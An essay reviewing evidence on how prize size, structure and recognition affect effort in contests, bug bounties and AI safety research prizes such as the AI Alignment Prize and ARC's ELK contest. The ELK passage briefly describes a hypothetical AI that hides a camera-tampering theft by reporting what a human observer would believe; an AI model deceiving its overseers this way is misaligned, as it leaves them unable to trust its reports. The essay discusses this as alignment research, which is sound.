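People in these competitive rooms worked about nine hours longer when there was a prize fund. They averaged just under 11 hours overall, which implies roughly 7 hours without the fund and 16 with it. The effect was about the same in rooms where people worked in teams of five. Nobody had picked a room for its money, so the extra hours reflect greater effort rather than a difference in who was in the room.

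The size of the response is surprising, because an average participant's share of the fund was $50, or about $5.50 for each extra hour of work. Some may have overrated their chances of winning, and some may have lived in countries where $500 was a lot of money. Enjoyment could also explain it, since a small prize can persuade people to work many more hours if they like most of what they do in a contest. The prize fund may also have made participants value a high rank in their room more.

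Programmers in the other rooms could also win something, because there was a separate prize of $1,000 and VIP access to one of the last Space Shuttle launches for the best code in the whole contest. Boudreau and Lakhani therefore compared a decent chance of beating 19 people with a slim chance of beating more than 1,000, and didn't measure how hard programmers work when there is nothing to win.

Boudreau and Lakhani designed their experiment mainly to test what happens when people can choose how they work. They paired participants by skill rating and asked one member of each pair whether they would rather compete alone or join a team. About half preferred to compete and 35 per cent preferred a team, and they got their choice. Those with no clear preference joined teams. The researchers assigned the other member of each pair to the same format without asking.

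Participants who had chosen to compete worked 14.9 hours on average, compared with 6.6 for their partners. The gap was much smaller among team members, 11.6 hours compared with 9.0, and the evidence for it was weaker. Letting people who liked competing do so therefore increased the hours they worked by about as much as the $1,000 did.

These hours come from a survey the day after the contest, and people who had worked hard because they liked the format may also have exaggerated more. But submissions followed the same pattern among those who competed alone. People who had chosen to compete alone made an average of 3.8 submissions, compared with 2.0 for their partners. Team members who had chosen teams submitted less often than their partners, perhaps because they coordinated better.

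Being asked could have made people feel more committed. Boudreau and Lakhani found no sign of this among participants with no preference, but their estimate was too imprecise to rule out a difference of several hours.

More hours don't necessarily produce better code. According to Innovation Growth Lab's summary of a 2015 working paper by Boudreau and Lakhani, cash roughly doubled performance, and so did a preference for competing. Sorting people by skill changed performance by only 5 per cent.

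Among AI safety contests, ARC's estimation contest is the closest match because it also asks for an algorithm, scores entries automatically and lets entrants try again after seeing their score. A written research contest is a much worse match because entrants may wait weeks for their results.

The participants were also unusual in having joined a platform built around competition, and even among them only half clearly preferred to compete alone. The share could well be lower among safety researchers. If a contest is open only to individuals, people who would have been happy in a team may do much less work, and making up the difference with a larger prize may be expensive. Hackathons that accept both teams and individuals avoid some of this problem.

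### One large prize or ten smaller ones

*The Effects of Prize Structures on Innovative Performance* (Graff Zivin and Lyons, 2020) describes a weekend contest run with Thermo Fisher Scientific, a life sciences company, in Baja California, Mexico. Entrants had 54 hours to design software that would help small clinics and laboratories share medical equipment. The 132 entrants were 93 individuals and 39 teams of two or three.

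After registration closed, the researchers randomly split the entrants in half. One half competed for a single prize of $15,000, about 79 per cent of a Mexican software developer's annual income. The other half competed for ten prizes with the same total: $6,000, $3,000, $1,500, $900 and six of $600. Three judges scored each submission without knowing which half it came from.

About a third of entrants in each half submitted something, so the smaller prizes didn't lead more people to finish. Submissions for the single prize ranked about 15 per cent higher overall, but chance could easily explain that difference. They ranked almost 25 per cent higher for novelty, which chance is much less likely to explain. There was no clear effect on the judges' scores for functionality, ease of use, range of uses or fit to the problem. The researchers had expected a difference only in novelty, which makes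 it less likely that they picked out a lucky result from the five criteria.

This fits the theory of Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin, who favour a single prize when contestants can choose how risky their entries are. A competent, conventional design has a fair chance of winning $600 when there are ten prizes, but very little chance of winning when there is only one. Graff Zivin and Lyons expected the most risk-tolerant entrants to respond most strongly, but the effect on novelty was about the same for cautious entrants. With only about 42 submissions, they could have missed a real difference between the two groups.

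There was also some evidence that teams were about 50 per cent more likely to submit when there was a single prize, while individuals were equally likely to submit either way, though the numbers are again small.

Most entrants in both halves told the researchers that they would have preferred several prizes, including the winner of the $15,000, who was surveyed before the results came out. An organiser who followed this preference would probably have received less original work.

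Real contests usually announce how they will divide the money before people register. Graff Zivin and Lyons announced only the total, so a single prize could not deter anyone from entering. If they had announced a single prize, people who need a reasonable chance of being paid might have stayed away, and the theory suggests that such people are the main reason to offer several prizes. The experiment supports a single prize for getting original work from people who have already entered, but it doesn't show whether the same people would have entered if they had known there was only one prize.

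A weekend AI safety hackathon closely resembles the Baja California contest, which was the same length, accepted teams and had experts judge prototypes. The comparison is weaker for research prizes that take months, because an entrant whose gamble fails loses perhaps half a year rather than a weekend. The judges in Baja California also assessed novelty by asking whether anything similar was on the market. A new idea in alignment must also be correct, and checking that may take a specialist days.

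A single prize looks less suitable for red-teaming, since someone aiming for one spectacular jailbreak may ignore many ordinary ones. Graff Zivin and Lyons didn't test payment per result, which is how Gray Swan and its sponsors distributed part of their money in 2025.

### Recognition without money

Wikipedia is a good place to study recognition by itself because its editors are volunteers and mostly use pseudonyms. For *Fostering Public Good Contributions with Symbolic Awards*, Gallus (2017) worked with respected editors of the German-language edition to create an award for newcomers called the Edelweiss with Star. Recipients got a picture and a message on their discussion page, and a place on a public list of winners.

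Each month from September 2012 to July 2013, Gallus removed vandals, advertisers and duplicate accounts from the list of new editors, which left about 370 who had made a genuine contribution. She chose 150 at random to receive an award. Recipients read in the award message that there had been more than 4,000 newcomers that month, which was true but made the award seem far more selective than it was. The newcomers who missed out were unlikely to know that the award existed.

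In the following month, 42 per cent of recipients edited Wikipedia again, compared with 35 per cent of the others. When Gallus counted only edits to articles, the figures were 36 and 32 per cent. Recipients were also more likely to remain active in each of the next four quarters. Some of that later difference may have come from the second-level and third-level awards that the experienced editors gave to selected recipients of the first.

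Career benefits can't explain the result, because an employer would see at most a pseudonym. Lerner and Tirole had treated peer respect and career benefits as a single incentive in open-source software. On Wikipedia, respect had an effect without career benefits, even though the recipients had only just joined and hardly knew the people honouring them.

Gallus thinks the award may have led recipients to see themselves as members of the community. Her evidence is that they were more likely to take on coordination and maintenance, which are tedious and get little attention. An award might persuade a few more people to do similar work in AI safety, such as repeating other people's experiments.

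Other forms of recognition may work differently. The Edelweiss award was a surprise, so nobody edited Wikipedia in order to win it. The experiment shows that recognition can keep people who have already contributed, but it did not test whether a promised award attracts new ones. With a leaderboard, people know in advance that they can earn recognition, but most of them also see that they are losing. Gallus notes that experiments on telling people their rank have had mixed results, and that volunteers who learn they do more than average may decide they have done enough. She also cites a field experiment by Lacetera and Macis in which medals encouraged blood donors only if the organisers awarded them publicly.

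Red-teaming platforms resemble Wikipedia in that people often use pseudonyms, an attempt can take minutes, and the operator wants newcomers to come back. A cheap award after someone's first successful break might be worth trying. Entering a research prize contest takes far more work, and someone who would make another Wikipedia edit after receiving a picture of a flower wouldn't necessarily spend another month on an essay. Gallus also didn't measure the quality of the edits, so a platform that copied her award would have to check whether the people who stayed were finding anything useful.

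### Paying people who already want to help

Bénabou and Tirole's theory of crowding out suggests that a prize should be least effective, and might even backfire, where people take part to look or feel helpful. A hospital is a reasonable place to test this. In *Motivating Effort In Contributing to Public Goods Inside Organizations*, Blasco, Jung and colleagues (2016) invited the 1,200 employees of a medical centre to propose workplace improvements, and randomly varied the appeal. Appeals that offered the chance of a prize produced three times as much participation as those that relied on non-financial motives such as prestige.

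If the prize put off any of the doctors, nurses and other staff who wanted to help, it attracted many more people than it lost. As in an AI safety prize contest, entrants got only a chance of payment. The main difference is that writing a proposal to improve one's own workplace takes much less time and specialist knowledge than writing a paper on alignment. Participation could also still have been low after tripling, for example if it rose from 1 per cent of staff to 3 per cent.

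Economists have worried most about crowding out when payments are very small. Gallus cites Gneezy and Rustichini's *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000) for the claim that a small cash reward for volunteers is often worse than none. None of the contest experiments tested a token sum. The lower reward on Taskcn was the going rate, and the TopCoder programmers were competing for a fund of $1,000. Because crowding out was less likely at these amounts, the experiments are weak evidence against it.

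How an organiser presents the money may matter as much as the amount. A share of the TopCoder fund was worth $50 on average, but the programmers saw $1,000. In Gray Swan's 2025 challenge, the payment for a successful break could have been as little as $5. Someone who enjoys breaking models could reasonably see $5 as a small bonus or as a low valuation of their skill. If they see it as a low valuation, the organiser might get more work by putting the money into larger prizes instead.

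Red-teaming platforms could test this fairly easily. The 2025 challenge had nearly 2,000 participants, almost twice as many as the TopCoder experiment. An operator could randomly offer half its participants $5 per break and the other half only points, keep the top prizes the same for both, and count how many distinct faults each half found and how many people in each returned for the next event. The operator would need to keep the points-only half from learning about the $5 payments, since resentment could reduce their effort and make the payments look more effective than they were.

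## What happened when real reward schemes changed

The experiments lasted days or weeks, and few participants could have lived on the prizes. Companies that run bug bounties sometimes change what they pay or whom they let in, which affects people who may earn much of their income from bounties. The effects of these changes are harder to interpret than experimental results because companies choose when to make them and often change something else at about the same time. None of the schemes below was for AI safety, and most paid people to find security flaws in ordinary software.

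### Google triples its top reward

In July 2024 Google raised its main bug bounty rewards, which had barely changed since 2013. The maximum reward for a flaw in its most sensitive services rose from $31,337 to $101,010, while rewards for its least important services stayed the same. In *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025), all affiliated with Google, used the company's internal records to study how bug hunters responded.

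The researchers counted distinct vulnerabilities rather than reports, because most reports to Google lead to nothing and some describe a vulnerability that someone else has already found. The programme received 957 vulnerabilities from 487 people in 2023 and 2024. For comparison, they used two other Google bounties whose rewards had stayed the same, which received 367 vulnerabilities from 199 people.

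After the increase, the main programme received about 13 more vulnerabilities a month. Based on the totals, this was a rise of 35 per cent, from roughly 37 a month to 50. The comparison programmes received 11 per cent more, which could easily be due to chance.

The effect on the total is less certain than it looks. After allowing for existing trends, Wang and colleagues still estimated a jump of 13 a month in July, but the plausible range ran from about 3 fewer to 29 more. A sudden jump may be the wrong thing to look for, since a fault can take months to find even if people start searching on the day of the announcement.

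The table gives their elasticities, with monthly counts before and after the change. The counts for all faults and for severe faults were calculated from other figures in the study.

| Faults counted | Per month before | Per month after | Elasticity | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All faults | About 37 | About 50 | 0.21 | 0.09 to 0.45 |
| High or critical severity | About 10 | About 16 | 0.26 | 0.08 to 0.65 |
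| Exceptionally good report | 1.5 | 5.7 | 2.16 | 0.70 to 9.00 |
| In the most sensitive services | 0.3 | 3.3 | 7.24 | 2.20 to 32.44 |
| Comparison programmes, all faults | 14.9 | 16.5 | 0.14 | −0.70 to 1.80 |

The response was by far the largest for the most sensitive services, where the top reward had tripled. Hunters found about six faults there in the 18 months before the change and 20 in the six months after it. The average payment per fault rose from $7,417 to $16,626. Google's monthly spending on these faults therefore rose from about $2,500 to $55,000, and each extra fault cost roughly $17,600. That is probably cheap for a company whose services have billions of users, if its own engineers would have missed the fault, but Wang and colleagues had no data on that.

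An elasticity of 7 shouldn't be taken literally, because it rests on 26 faults and comes from dividing a 900 per cent rise in faults by a 124 per cent rise in payment. With changes this large, that method gives a much higher figure than the constant-elasticity formula, which gives about 2.9 here. Even 2.9 is far above anything in the Taskcn experiment, where tripling the reward increased valid translations with an elasticity of about 0.4.

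The overall elasticity of 0.21, by contrast, is probably too low. Wang and colleagues measured the reward by the average payment per fault, which depends partly on which faults people find. Suppose a company pays $500 each for 90 minor faults and $5,000 each for 10 serious ones, an average of $950. If hunters find 80 minor faults and 20 serious ones the next year, the average rises to $1,400 although no reward has changed. The mix of faults may have changed in a similar way in the comparison programmes, where the average payment rose by 76 per cent with no change in the posted rewards. In the main programme, the average payment rose by about 170 per cent, more than it did for exceptional reports or for faults in the most sensitive services. Part of that rise must have come from a shift towards better-paid faults, so the reward for any given fault rose by less than the increase used to calculate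 the elasticity.

Where hunters searched and how well they wrote up their findings changed more clearly than the severity of the faults they found. The share of faults rated high or critical rose by only 4 percentage points, which may be chance. Google had raised rewards most for particular services, and hunters seem to have searched those services more as a result. A developer that paid more for jailbreaks on one subject could expect more work on that subject, but not necessarily more serious jailbreaks.

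### Who found the extra faults

In the first six months after the change, newcomers found a larger share of all faults than in the previous six months or the same months of 2023. Veterans found fewer faults than before, but the drop was no larger than expected from normal turnover. In the most sensitive services, however, veterans found more faults than before, and they also wrote more of the exceptional reports. They apparently already had the ability to do this work but had been spending their time elsewhere.

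The number of newcomers hardly changed, although the basic Tullock model predicts that a bigger prize brings in more people. Most people who sent Google a first report still never found a real fault. But a small group of newcomers after July 2024 was much more productive at finding faults than earlier newcomers, and the difference didn't depend on any single person.

Wang and colleagues explain this by dividing bug hunters into two types. Some come across a fault while using Google's products and report it if the reward justifies the effort of writing it up. More money makes little difference to them. Others look for faults as a serious source of income and choose among companies. A red-teaming platform may have a similar mix of casual players and professionals. If so, the number of participants would be a poor measure of whether a larger reward had worked.

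The productive newcomers might have been more skilled than earlier ones, or they might have worked harder because the pay was better. They might also have moved from other companies' bounty programmes. As far as Wang and colleagues know, no other large programme raised its rewards in this period, so Google's became more attractive by comparison. If the newcomers had stopped looking for flaws at another company, that company's loss would offset part of Google's gain.

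In October 2024 Google gave its Cloud products a separate bounty with similar rewards. Wang and colleagues counted both programmes together, so publicity for the new one may have produced some of the increase. When they removed all Cloud faults, about 40 per cent of the total, the overall rise disappeared, but the rises in the most sensitive services and in exceptional reports remained. This doesn't prove that the Cloud launch caused the overall rise, because a large grant drew some of the best hunters away from the non-Cloud programme that December, which could also have lowered the count. The evidence that higher pay increased the value of the faults reported is much stronger than the evidence that it increased their number.

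Even the stronger result covers only six months. Some hunters may already have known of promising places to look, and a burst of discoveries could fade once they had searched them. Google's software also changes constantly, and Wang and colleagues couldn't measure how many faults there were to find. Google's own reviewers decided which reports were exceptional, and they might have applied that label more readily after the change.

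In the nearest AI equivalent, OpenAI doubled its jailbreak reward in July 2026, but the programme is private, which limits how many new people can respond.

### The low elasticity on HackerOne

HackerOne runs bug bounties for other companies, most of them much smaller than Google. In *Hacking for good*, Sridhar and Ng (2021) analysed its records from August 2014 to January 2020, which included more than 50,000 valid reports. (Ng worked for HackerOne.) They estimated an elasticity between 0.1 and 0.2 for a typical programme and concluded that hackers are largely motivated by things other than money.

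The study had no single large change in rewards to examine, so it compared months in which programmes paid higher and lower average bounties, adjusting for the age of the programme and the time it took to fix faults. In the main estimates, doubling the bounty is associated with about half an extra valid report a month. The median programme received four a month, which is why the estimated elasticity is so low.

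Sridhar and Ng warn that this probably underestimates the effect of money on effort, because they couldn't measure how severe the faults were. Severe faults are harder to find and pay more. A month with only one discovery, worth $10,000, would look as if a high bounty had attracted hardly anyone, while a month with eight trivial reports at $100 each would look as if a low bounty had attracted many people.

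Even if the estimate is right, it doesn't show that hackers care little about money, because the number of faults they find is a poor measure of the hours they work. Suppose a company quadruples its reward and hackers double their hours, an elasticity of 0.5. If the easy faults have already been found, doubling the hours might turn up only 41 per cent more faults, an elasticity of 0.25. The gap between the two elasticities will be wider in a well-tested product, where even a big increase in effort may find very little. Sridhar and Ng found that programmes received fewer valid reports as they aged, which fits this explanation.

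The Google study gives another reason for caution, because an elasticity of 0.2 for all faults coincided with a tenfold rise in faults in the most sensitive services. If Wang and colleagues had looked only at the total, they might have reached the same conclusion as Sridhar and Ng.

We also can't infer from a low elasticity what would happen if the money disappeared. A hunter who would work almost as hard for $400 as for $800 might not work at all without pay. Zrahia, Markovich and Kretschmer (2025) report in *Platform Openness* that nearly half of the programmes on Bugcrowd, HackerOne's main rival, offer only recognition, yet most submissions go to those that pay. Companies that pay may differ in other ways, so this only suggests that money attracts hunters. In surveys, bug hunters also name rewards among their strongest motives.

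HackerOne staff told Sridhar and Ng that beginners wanted exposure and cared little about money, whereas the best hackers had plenty of options and cared more about it. Google's results fit this well. The top 7 per cent of hackers on HackerOne submit nearly 40 per cent of valid reports, so a higher reward could be worth paying for an organiser even if most participants don't respond to it.

The evidence from HackerOne on recognition is mixed. If hackers mainly wanted to impress employers, they should prefer to find flaws at famous companies. Sridhar and Ng used Twitter followers as a rough measure of a company's fame and found that it had almost no effect. A programme at the 75th percentile for followers received only 0.09 more valid reports a month than one at the 25th. However, they also cite HackerOne's finding that activity rises sharply when a company starts publishing the vulnerabilities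 hackers have found. Hackers may care more about whether others can see their work than about how famous the company is. If so, non-disclosure agreements would make AI bounties less attractive, though hackers who get into these bounties may already have a reputation.

### More time and the same rewards

The Covid-19 pandemic changed what people could do with their time, but bounties did not generally rise. Zrahia, Gandal and colleagues (2022), in *The Simple Economics of an External Shock*, compared activity on Bugcrowd from March to May in each year from 2017 to 2021. Many countries were in lockdown during those months of 2020, and many people had lost their jobs or were on leave.

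Submissions rose from 21,157 in 2019 to 53,098 in 2020, then fell to 30,955 in 2021. The number of active hunters rose by 72 per cent in 2020, compared with 53 per cent the year before. People who joined during the 2020 period made 38 per cent of that period's submissions.

Much of this work duplicated other people's. Valid submissions rose by 172 per cent, but Bugcrowd's clients normally pay only the first person to report a fault, and the share of valid submissions that earned money fell from 36 to 16 per cent. The number of paid submissions therefore rose by only about a fifth. The average payment for a valid submission, counting unpaid ones as zero, fell by 66 per cent to $122.

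The supply of work more than doubled while the expected pay for it fell sharply. Newcomers probably didn't know how crowded the platform had become, and an unemployed person may accept poor odds that someone with a job would reject. In the Tullock model, participation depends on the value of the prize relative to the value of the entrant's time, so losing a job has much the same effect as a larger prize. The pandemic suggests that changes in how people value their time can affect participation more than any plausible increase in a bounty.

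Zrahia and colleagues did not observe job losses but inferred them partly from a later fall in submissions. The people who joined during the 2020 period made 89 per cent fewer submissions in the same months of 2021, when companies were hiring again. Earlier groups had made between 43 and 62 per cent fewer in their second year. But the 2020 newcomers had also faced much worse odds of being paid, and some may have left out of disappointment rather than for a new job.

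Concern about harm may also have contributed. In PortSwigger's *How is the Covid-19 pandemic affecting ethical hacking platforms?*, Bugcrowd's chief executive, Ashish Gupta, described hunters working harder to help customers whose staff were working from home. He had an obvious interest in describing them this way, and the article gives no figures on how many hunters did this. Boredom during lockdown would also have increased submissions.

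An AI safety contest that opens during university holidays or after a round of layoffs in the technology industry could get many more entries than the same contest six months later, and its organisers might credit the prize rather than the timing. They might also find, as Bugcrowd's clients did, that a large increase in entries produced only a small increase in useful results. Additional programmes could have made better use of the extra bug hunters, and Zrahia and colleagues estimate that paid submissions could have been more than twice as high if demand had kept pace with their numbers.

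### Opening an invitation-only programme

A company can also change who takes part without changing what it pays. On Bugcrowd, 92 per cent of programmes are private, so hunters need an invitation to join them. The 2025 study by Zrahia and colleagues compared private programmes with public ones, using more than 480,000 submissions made between 2012 and mid-2021.

Private programmes received about half of all submissions but 59 per cent of the distinct vulnerabilities and 66 per cent of the serious ones. Most of this advantage probably comes from the selection of more experienced hunters. When hunters first submitted to a private programme, they had already found an average of 97 vulnerabilities and earned $27,908 on the platform, compared with 11 vulnerabilities and $1,480 for public programmes.

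The study also followed 86 programmes that started private and later opened to everyone. They gained about 23 more submissions a week than programmes that stayed private. Six of these were new vulnerabilities, seven were duplicates, and the remaining ten or so were invalid or out of scope, so staff had to handle nearly three useless reports for every useful one.

Much of the surge faded within three or four weeks, although activity remained higher than in programmes that had stayed private. Programmes that opened later gained more, perhaps because the invited hunters had run out of ideas and new people brought different ones. Companies chose when to open, so those that opened may have expected a good response or publicised the change heavily. Zrahia and colleagues found no significant difference in earlier trends between programmes that opened and those that stayed private, which makes this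 source of bias less worrying but doesn't rule it out.

Terwiesch and Xu predict that open entry lowers the average quality of entries but improves the best one. Bugcrowd's records support the first prediction, but they support the second only indirectly, because a bounty pays for every new fault and has no single winner. Zrahia and colleagues recommend starting with invited hunters and opening the programme when their interest declines. This might suit a red-teaming challenge, where skilled invitees could find the obvious jailbreaks first, without hundreds of duplicate reports. It makes less sense for a one-off research prize, because an organiser usually can't tell in advance who will have the winning idea.

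### Ending cash rewards at curl

In January 2026 the maintainers of curl, a widely used free program for transferring data, announced that they would stop paying for reports of security flaws. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, complained that people were sending poor AI-written reports and that checking them was wearing out a small team.

The problem resembles the machine translations on Taskcn, where tripling the reward mostly brought in more useless entries. Language models make such entries even easier to produce. In the Tullock example with a $20,000 prize, cutting the cost of entry from $50 to 50 cents raises the number of entrants from 20 to 200.

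Removing the reward takes away the reason to submit weak reports in the hope of a payout, but it may also take away the reason for skilled people to spend a week on a difficult flaw. Which effect is larger depends on why the skilled people took part. On a well-known open-source project, many may want the credit or want to protect software they use themselves, so curl could probably stop paying with less risk than a company whose product has few devoted users. A drop in bad reports after January wouldn't prove that removing the reward caused it, because AI tools were also improving quickly, which affects the quality of reports whether or not anyone is paid.

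Wang and colleagues point out that the Google data come from 2024, before AI tools for finding bugs were in wide use. Their elasticities describe people who had to do most of the searching themselves. If hunters can now run a hundred searches with the effort one used to take, a higher reward might produce far more reports, both good and bad, than it did then.

### Rivals on TopCoder and medals for farm machinery

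*Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) analysed 9,661 software contests on TopCoder, the platform that later hosted the NASA experiment. More competitors made everyone try less hard, as the Tullock model predicts, but also made it more likely that someone would produce an exceptional solution. The loss of effort mattered more for routine problems, whereas the gain from more attempts was larger, and the loss of effort smaller, when nobody could be sure which approach would work.

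Many problems in AI safety research are uncertain in this way, which favours open contests with many entrants, provided the judges can recognise the best entry. TopCoder scored solutions objectively, so the best entry was easy to identify.

Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas (2012), in *Inducement Prizes and Innovation*, studied the competitions that the Royal Agricultural Society of England held for new farm machinery and other technology between 1839 and 1939. Prizes attracted more entrants and were associated with better patents in the same fields, and medals had a larger effect than money. The society chose some prize categories by a fixed rotation, rather than because those fields were already booming.

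This is some of the best evidence that recognition can matter more than cash in a contest for new ideas, but a Victorian medal was also worth money. A manufacturer could use it in advertisements, and farmers who couldn't assess a machine themselves could rely on the society's judgment. An AI safety award would work the same way only if employers or funders trusted the judges, and a new organisation may take years to earn that trust.

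## The record of AI safety research prizes

Few organisers have run the same AI safety research prize twice, so there are hardly any cases in which only the prize money changed. The closest is the AI Alignment Prize, which had four rounds between November 2017 and December 2018. Zvi Mowshowitz and Vladimir Slepnev organised it. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who later led ARC, funded it and had the final say on the first winners.

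### Four rounds of the AI Alignment Prize

*Announcing the AI Alignment Prize* (Mowshowitz and Slepnev, 2017) offered $5,000 for new ideas about keeping the goals of smarter-than-human AI in line with humanity's. Entries could be any length, and blog posts counted. More than 40 came in over two months. In *Announcement AI alignment prize winners and next round*, Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano (2018) said this was far more than they had dared to hope for, awarded six winners a total of $15,000, and promised at least $10,000 for the second round. *Announcement AI alignment prize round 2 winners and next* (Mowshowitz and Slepnev, 2018) set the same minimum for the third round, and a later announcement (Mowshowitz and Slepnev, 2018) kept it for the fourth.

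| Round | Open | Advertised minimum | Paid | Entries | Winners | Paid per entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nov–Dec 2017 | $5,000 | $15,000 | 40 | 6 | $375 |
| 2 | Jan–Mar 2018 | $10,000 | $15,000 | 37 | 5 | $405 |
| 3 | Apr–Jun 2018 | $10,000 | $10,000 | 12 | 2 | $833 |
| 4 | Jul–Dec 2018 | $10,000 | $20,000 | 10 | 4 | $2,000 |

Sempere's *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize* gives the total as $50,000, but the four payments it lists add up to $60,000. The awards the organisers announced support the higher figure.

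Payment per entry rose more than fivefold while the number of entries fell by three-quarters, but this doesn't show that money fails to attract people. First-round entrants knew only of a $5,000 offer, or $125 per entry, because the organisers raised the payout after the entries had come in. Fourth-round entrants knew only of a $10,000 minimum. For a given payout, payment per entry also rises when fewer people enter, for whatever reason.

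The advertised minimum better indicates what people were responding to. It stayed at $10,000 from the second round to the fourth, yet entries fell from 37 to 10, so something other than the posted offer must have changed. Part of the change may have been in people's expectations. After the organisers tripled the first fund, people could reasonably have hoped for more than the minimum in round two, but they had less reason to hope for that after round three paid exactly $10,000.

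The offer itself rose only once, when it doubled between the first and second rounds. Entries fell slightly, whereas the Tullock model with a fixed cost of entry predicts that doubling the prize would raise the number of entrants by about 41 per cent. However, the organisers admitted during the second round that they hadn't made it clear enough that the contest was continuing with more money, so some potential entrants may not have known about the increase.

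The entry counts for the four rounds aren't strictly comparable. The organisers reported 12 participants for round three, not 12 entries, and limited each person to one entry in round four. Earlier entrants often submitted several posts, although the organisers treated at least some of these sets as a single entry. These differences may exaggerate the fall in entries. However, the totals also hide part of the fall, because round four was open for more than five months, over twice as long as any other round. Entries per month fell from about 20 in round one to 15, then 5, then 2.

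### Why entries fell

When the organisers closed the prize in January 2019, they and their readers argued about what had gone wrong. One organiser put the early success down to novelty. A more specific version of that explanation is that the first round collected work people had already half finished. Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute won first prize for a post on the ways a measure can fail once someone optimises for it. In a comment on the announcement by Mowshowitz and colleagues, he said that a fifth of the post had sat in his drafts folder for months and that he probably wouldn't have finished it without the prize. A second round three months later would have found fewer such drafts. But Garrabrant also said that finishing the post got him writing publicly, and he won second prize in the next round with several new posts, so for him, at least, the first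 round seems to have led to more than one piece of work.

The same organiser thought the prize had too little prestige. He believed nobody would do good safety work for a mere chance at $5,000, and that offering ten times as much would mostly attract bad entries. He also expected low prestige to discourage people from entering, which would make winning mean even less. A reader objected that fewer entries also improve the odds of winning, which should bring people back, as the Tullock model implies. The share of entries that won did rise, from 15 per cent in round one to 40 per cent in round four. But nobody could have known in advance that only ten people would enter the fourth round, so it is a weak test of whether good odds can make up for lost prestige. Another reader thought the organisers had given up on money too early and that prizes might work if a productive researcher could make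 a living from them.

A third explanation was discouragement. One participant guessed that about 30 people without much background in the field had tried early on and stopped when they saw how polished the winning entries were. He had felt this himself in round two. Someone else hadn't entered because he expected a winning entry to take about a month. On Taskcn, a strong early entry drove away good translators instead, while weak ones kept entering. If the AI Alignment Prize mainly lost beginners, the average quality of its entries may have risen as the number fell. The organisers' decision to pay twice the minimum in the last round is consistent with this.

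Other readers complained that the prize went to people who would have done the work anyway. The first prize in round two had gone to a 67-page paper by Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter, and one reader saw no point in rewarding a paper that was already under way. In the discussion under *Announcement AI alignment prize round 2 winners and next*, the funder replied that he wanted a world in which people doing good alignment work had plenty of money. He added that a rule favouring work caused by the prize would push every winner to pretend that theirs was. This is a good defence if the aim is to support researchers, but a poor one if the aim is to prompt work that wouldn't otherwise happen. At least one reader said he had lost interest in the contest for this reason.

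Participants differed on how much the prize influenced their work. One researcher thought that, without the prize, an essay setting out a research agenda would probably have appeared much later or not at all, because of a reluctance to publish anything without a substantial theorem. Another considered writing more to win some of the money but did no extra work. One round-three winner had spent 5 to 10 hours a week for several months on a way to limit an AI's side effects, while studying molecule design. He also used the project in an application to a research centre and as statistics coursework, so it's hard to credit the prize with much of his effort.

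Money rarely came up as a motive. Everitt wrote that the recognition mattered more to him than the money. A reader of the first results said the prize had led him to put real effort into alignment, and he was confident the money wasn't why. He guessed that the prize showed amateurs like him that serious researchers wanted their ideas. This may explain the first-round surge better than novelty or the $5,000, since people need to learn only once that they are welcome. But winners and forum regulars are a small and unusual group, and they may play down money because doing so makes a better impression.

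One reader thought the organisers had stopped too soon. If a few very able people produce most good research, they might need more than a year to notice that prizes are reliably on offer and to learn the field. He wanted funders to commit to future rounds in advance. The organiser concluded instead that beginners needed small, gradual rewards, and that money for study and mentoring might do more than a competition. Many people had submitted their entries in public comments, so counting the first-time entrants in each round could still help to separate these explanations. Discouragement is more likely if beginners left and professionals stayed, while novelty or prestige looks like the better explanation if both left at the same rate.

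### A prize for clearing a bar

ARC tried a different design in early 2022. Its contest was about eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which means training a model to answer honestly when it knows something its trainers can't check. *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* (Karnofsky, 2022) describes ARC's example of an AI guarding a diamond. A thief might take the diamond and tamper with the camera. The AI might know this, but if its training rewarded answers that people judged correct, it may have learned to report what a person watching the camera would believe.

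The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 for any proposal that dealt with all the counterexamples ARC had published, and a very promising new idea could win $50,000. ARC set no limit on the number of prizes, so one person's success took little away from anyone else unless ARC posted a counterexample to a similar idea first. This makes ELK closer to a bug bounty than to an ordinary prize contest, and entrants had less reason to reduce their effort as more people entered. ARC also offered to tell people whether a rough outline was on the right track.

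The contest drew 197 proposals. According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, ARC gave 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. The number and quality of the entries surprised the judges, and several contained tricks or counterexamples that were new to them. But most entries explored approaches that ARC had already considered, and nobody won $50,000. ARC had said it would pay for familiar ideas too, because it wanted people to learn the problem well enough to start contributing. The 32 prizes are a success by that standard, but a funder who wanted only new ideas would have spent much of the $274,000 on work that ARC had already done.

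The earliest entries earned more on average. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports awards of $70,000 for the first 30 proposals, or about $2,300 each. If the final total includes that sum, the other 167 earned about $1,200 each. The most eager people may have entered first, or later entrants may have faced a longer list of counterexamples.

Unusually, several people recorded how long they spent. Karnofsky put in 20 to 30 hours on proposals that would have won $15,000 if he hadn't been on ARC's board. That is $500 to $750 an hour, though he had discussed AI risk with Christiano for years. One person who had co-written the original ELK report thought she would have needed about 20 hours for an even chance at $5,000, an expected $125 an hour ignoring the larger prizes. If, as a guess, the average proposal took 20 hours, ARC paid about $70 per hour of work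 across all proposals, not counting its own time as judge.

Those are good rates, but Karnofsky barely used them to persuade people to enter. He wrote that the contest existed mostly to find researchers whom ARC might hire, and he recommended it to everyone else as a way to understand alignment research. An ARC employee wrote in the comments that someone with a technical degree and no background in alignment who produced a decent proposal in about 30 hours would be a fairly good fit for the field. This is unusually direct signalling, since the judge of the contest was also the employer. ALTER, an alignment research organisation, later offered $50,000 for the best contribution to one mathematical research agenda by October 2023, and its terms said that winners might also get a job.

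The comments under Karnofsky's post suggest that a lack of confidence kept some people out. A machine-learning engineer with about seven years' experience had thought of two strategies after two hours' reading but held them back, not wanting to waste ARC's time, until ARC staff asked him to send them in. A manager at a charity took a week off work for the contest and felt he had learned most of what he could in the first three days. A software engineer wrote that this was the first time he had thought he might be able to help with alignment. None of them mentioned the money, but Karnofsky had asked about time and experience, and people who mainly wanted $5,000 had no reason to comment.

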